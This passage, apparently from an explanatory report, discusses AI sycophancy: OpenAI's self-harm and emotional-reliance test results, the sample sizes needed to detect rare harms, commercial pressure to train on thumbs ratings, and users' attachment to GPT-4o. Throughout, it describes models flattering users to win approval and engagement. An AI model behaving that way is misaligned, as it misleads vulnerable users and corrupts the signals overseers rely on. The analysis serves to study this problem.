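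OpenAI later focused more on users in distress. In October 2025, it reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August safety report for ChatGPT's new default models, has no separate section on sycophancy, but it includes tests for emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model.

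On the self-harm test, 90.1% of messages from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the new models, followed OpenAI's policies, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for its predecessor. But live experiments had found no increase in undesirable responses, so OpenAI again had a favourable live result and a warning from another source. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.

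The live evidence was more relevant this time because OpenAI looked for harmful answers, whereas the 2025 test measured what users liked. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, so their failure rates don't represent ordinary use. Still, rare harms are easy to miss. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly, a company needs about 235,000 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, and about 4.3 million to detect a 20% increase. OpenAI did not report the size of its experiments.

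A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three of these tests. The company also began requiring Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them widely as coding agents. The main reason for this requirement was the models' hacking ability, so it is not evidence that an unpleasant personality would now block a launch.

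According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026), an online summary of company announcements, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1 on the company's Petri tests. Anthropic and OpenAI used different tests, so these figures can't be used to compare how sycophantic their models are.

### The pressure to keep using user signals

Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reports that making ChatGPT less sycophantic reduced engagement. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

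In December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) explains that these signals include one-click feedback from users, as opposed to professional evaluations. It reports that an earlier shift towards such feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and had also greatly increased the number of daily users. Altman believed the company had since dealt with the worst effects.

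Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that Altman also wanted OpenAI to lead LM Arena, which ranks models by asking people to choose between two answers to the same prompt. A company that trained on user approval could therefore expect to gain both rank and daily use, and both gains might be partly due to flattery.

The report of a "wow" bump comes from one unnamed person and includes no figures. If accurate, it suggests that user feedback can raise engagement far more than it did in most published tests, where the effects were modest. GPT-4o also improved in other ways during this period, so user feedback may not explain all of the increase.

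Such data is still worth collecting because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and users encounter problems that labellers never see. OpenAI admitted that it had not paid enough attention to how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Users can also have reasonable preferences that a company's experts don't share. For example, some people found GPT-5 cold when it replaced GPT-4o, and people can want a warmer chatbot without wanting to be deceived.

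The objection is to rewarding a model for approval and then judging it by thumbs ratings and return visits, since flattery can raise all three. The company also has a financial reason to believe a favourable result.

Some uses of feedback carry less risk. OpenAI has collected conversations in which users reported factual errors, and it tests whether new models make mistakes on the same prompts. For GPT-5.6, a separate model with web access checked the facts, and Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than its predecessor's. Users help find the errors, but their approval doesn't determine the score. The method works better for factual errors than for flattery, because checking the web doesn't show how much encouragement a user needed.

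GPT-5 also used hybrid feedback to train its router, which sends each request to either the fast model or the reasoning model. The router learned from when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. This training can lead the router to favour the more flattering model, but it doesn't make either model more flattering.

Among other developers, Meta's character team kept predicted reactions out of its rewards, while Meta's assistant team and Cursor built rewards from users' responses.

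OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), 0.1% of users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day. One user wrote that every model could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. People this attached would probably count among the model's most satisfied users by their ratings and return visits, even if some of them would have been better off without it.
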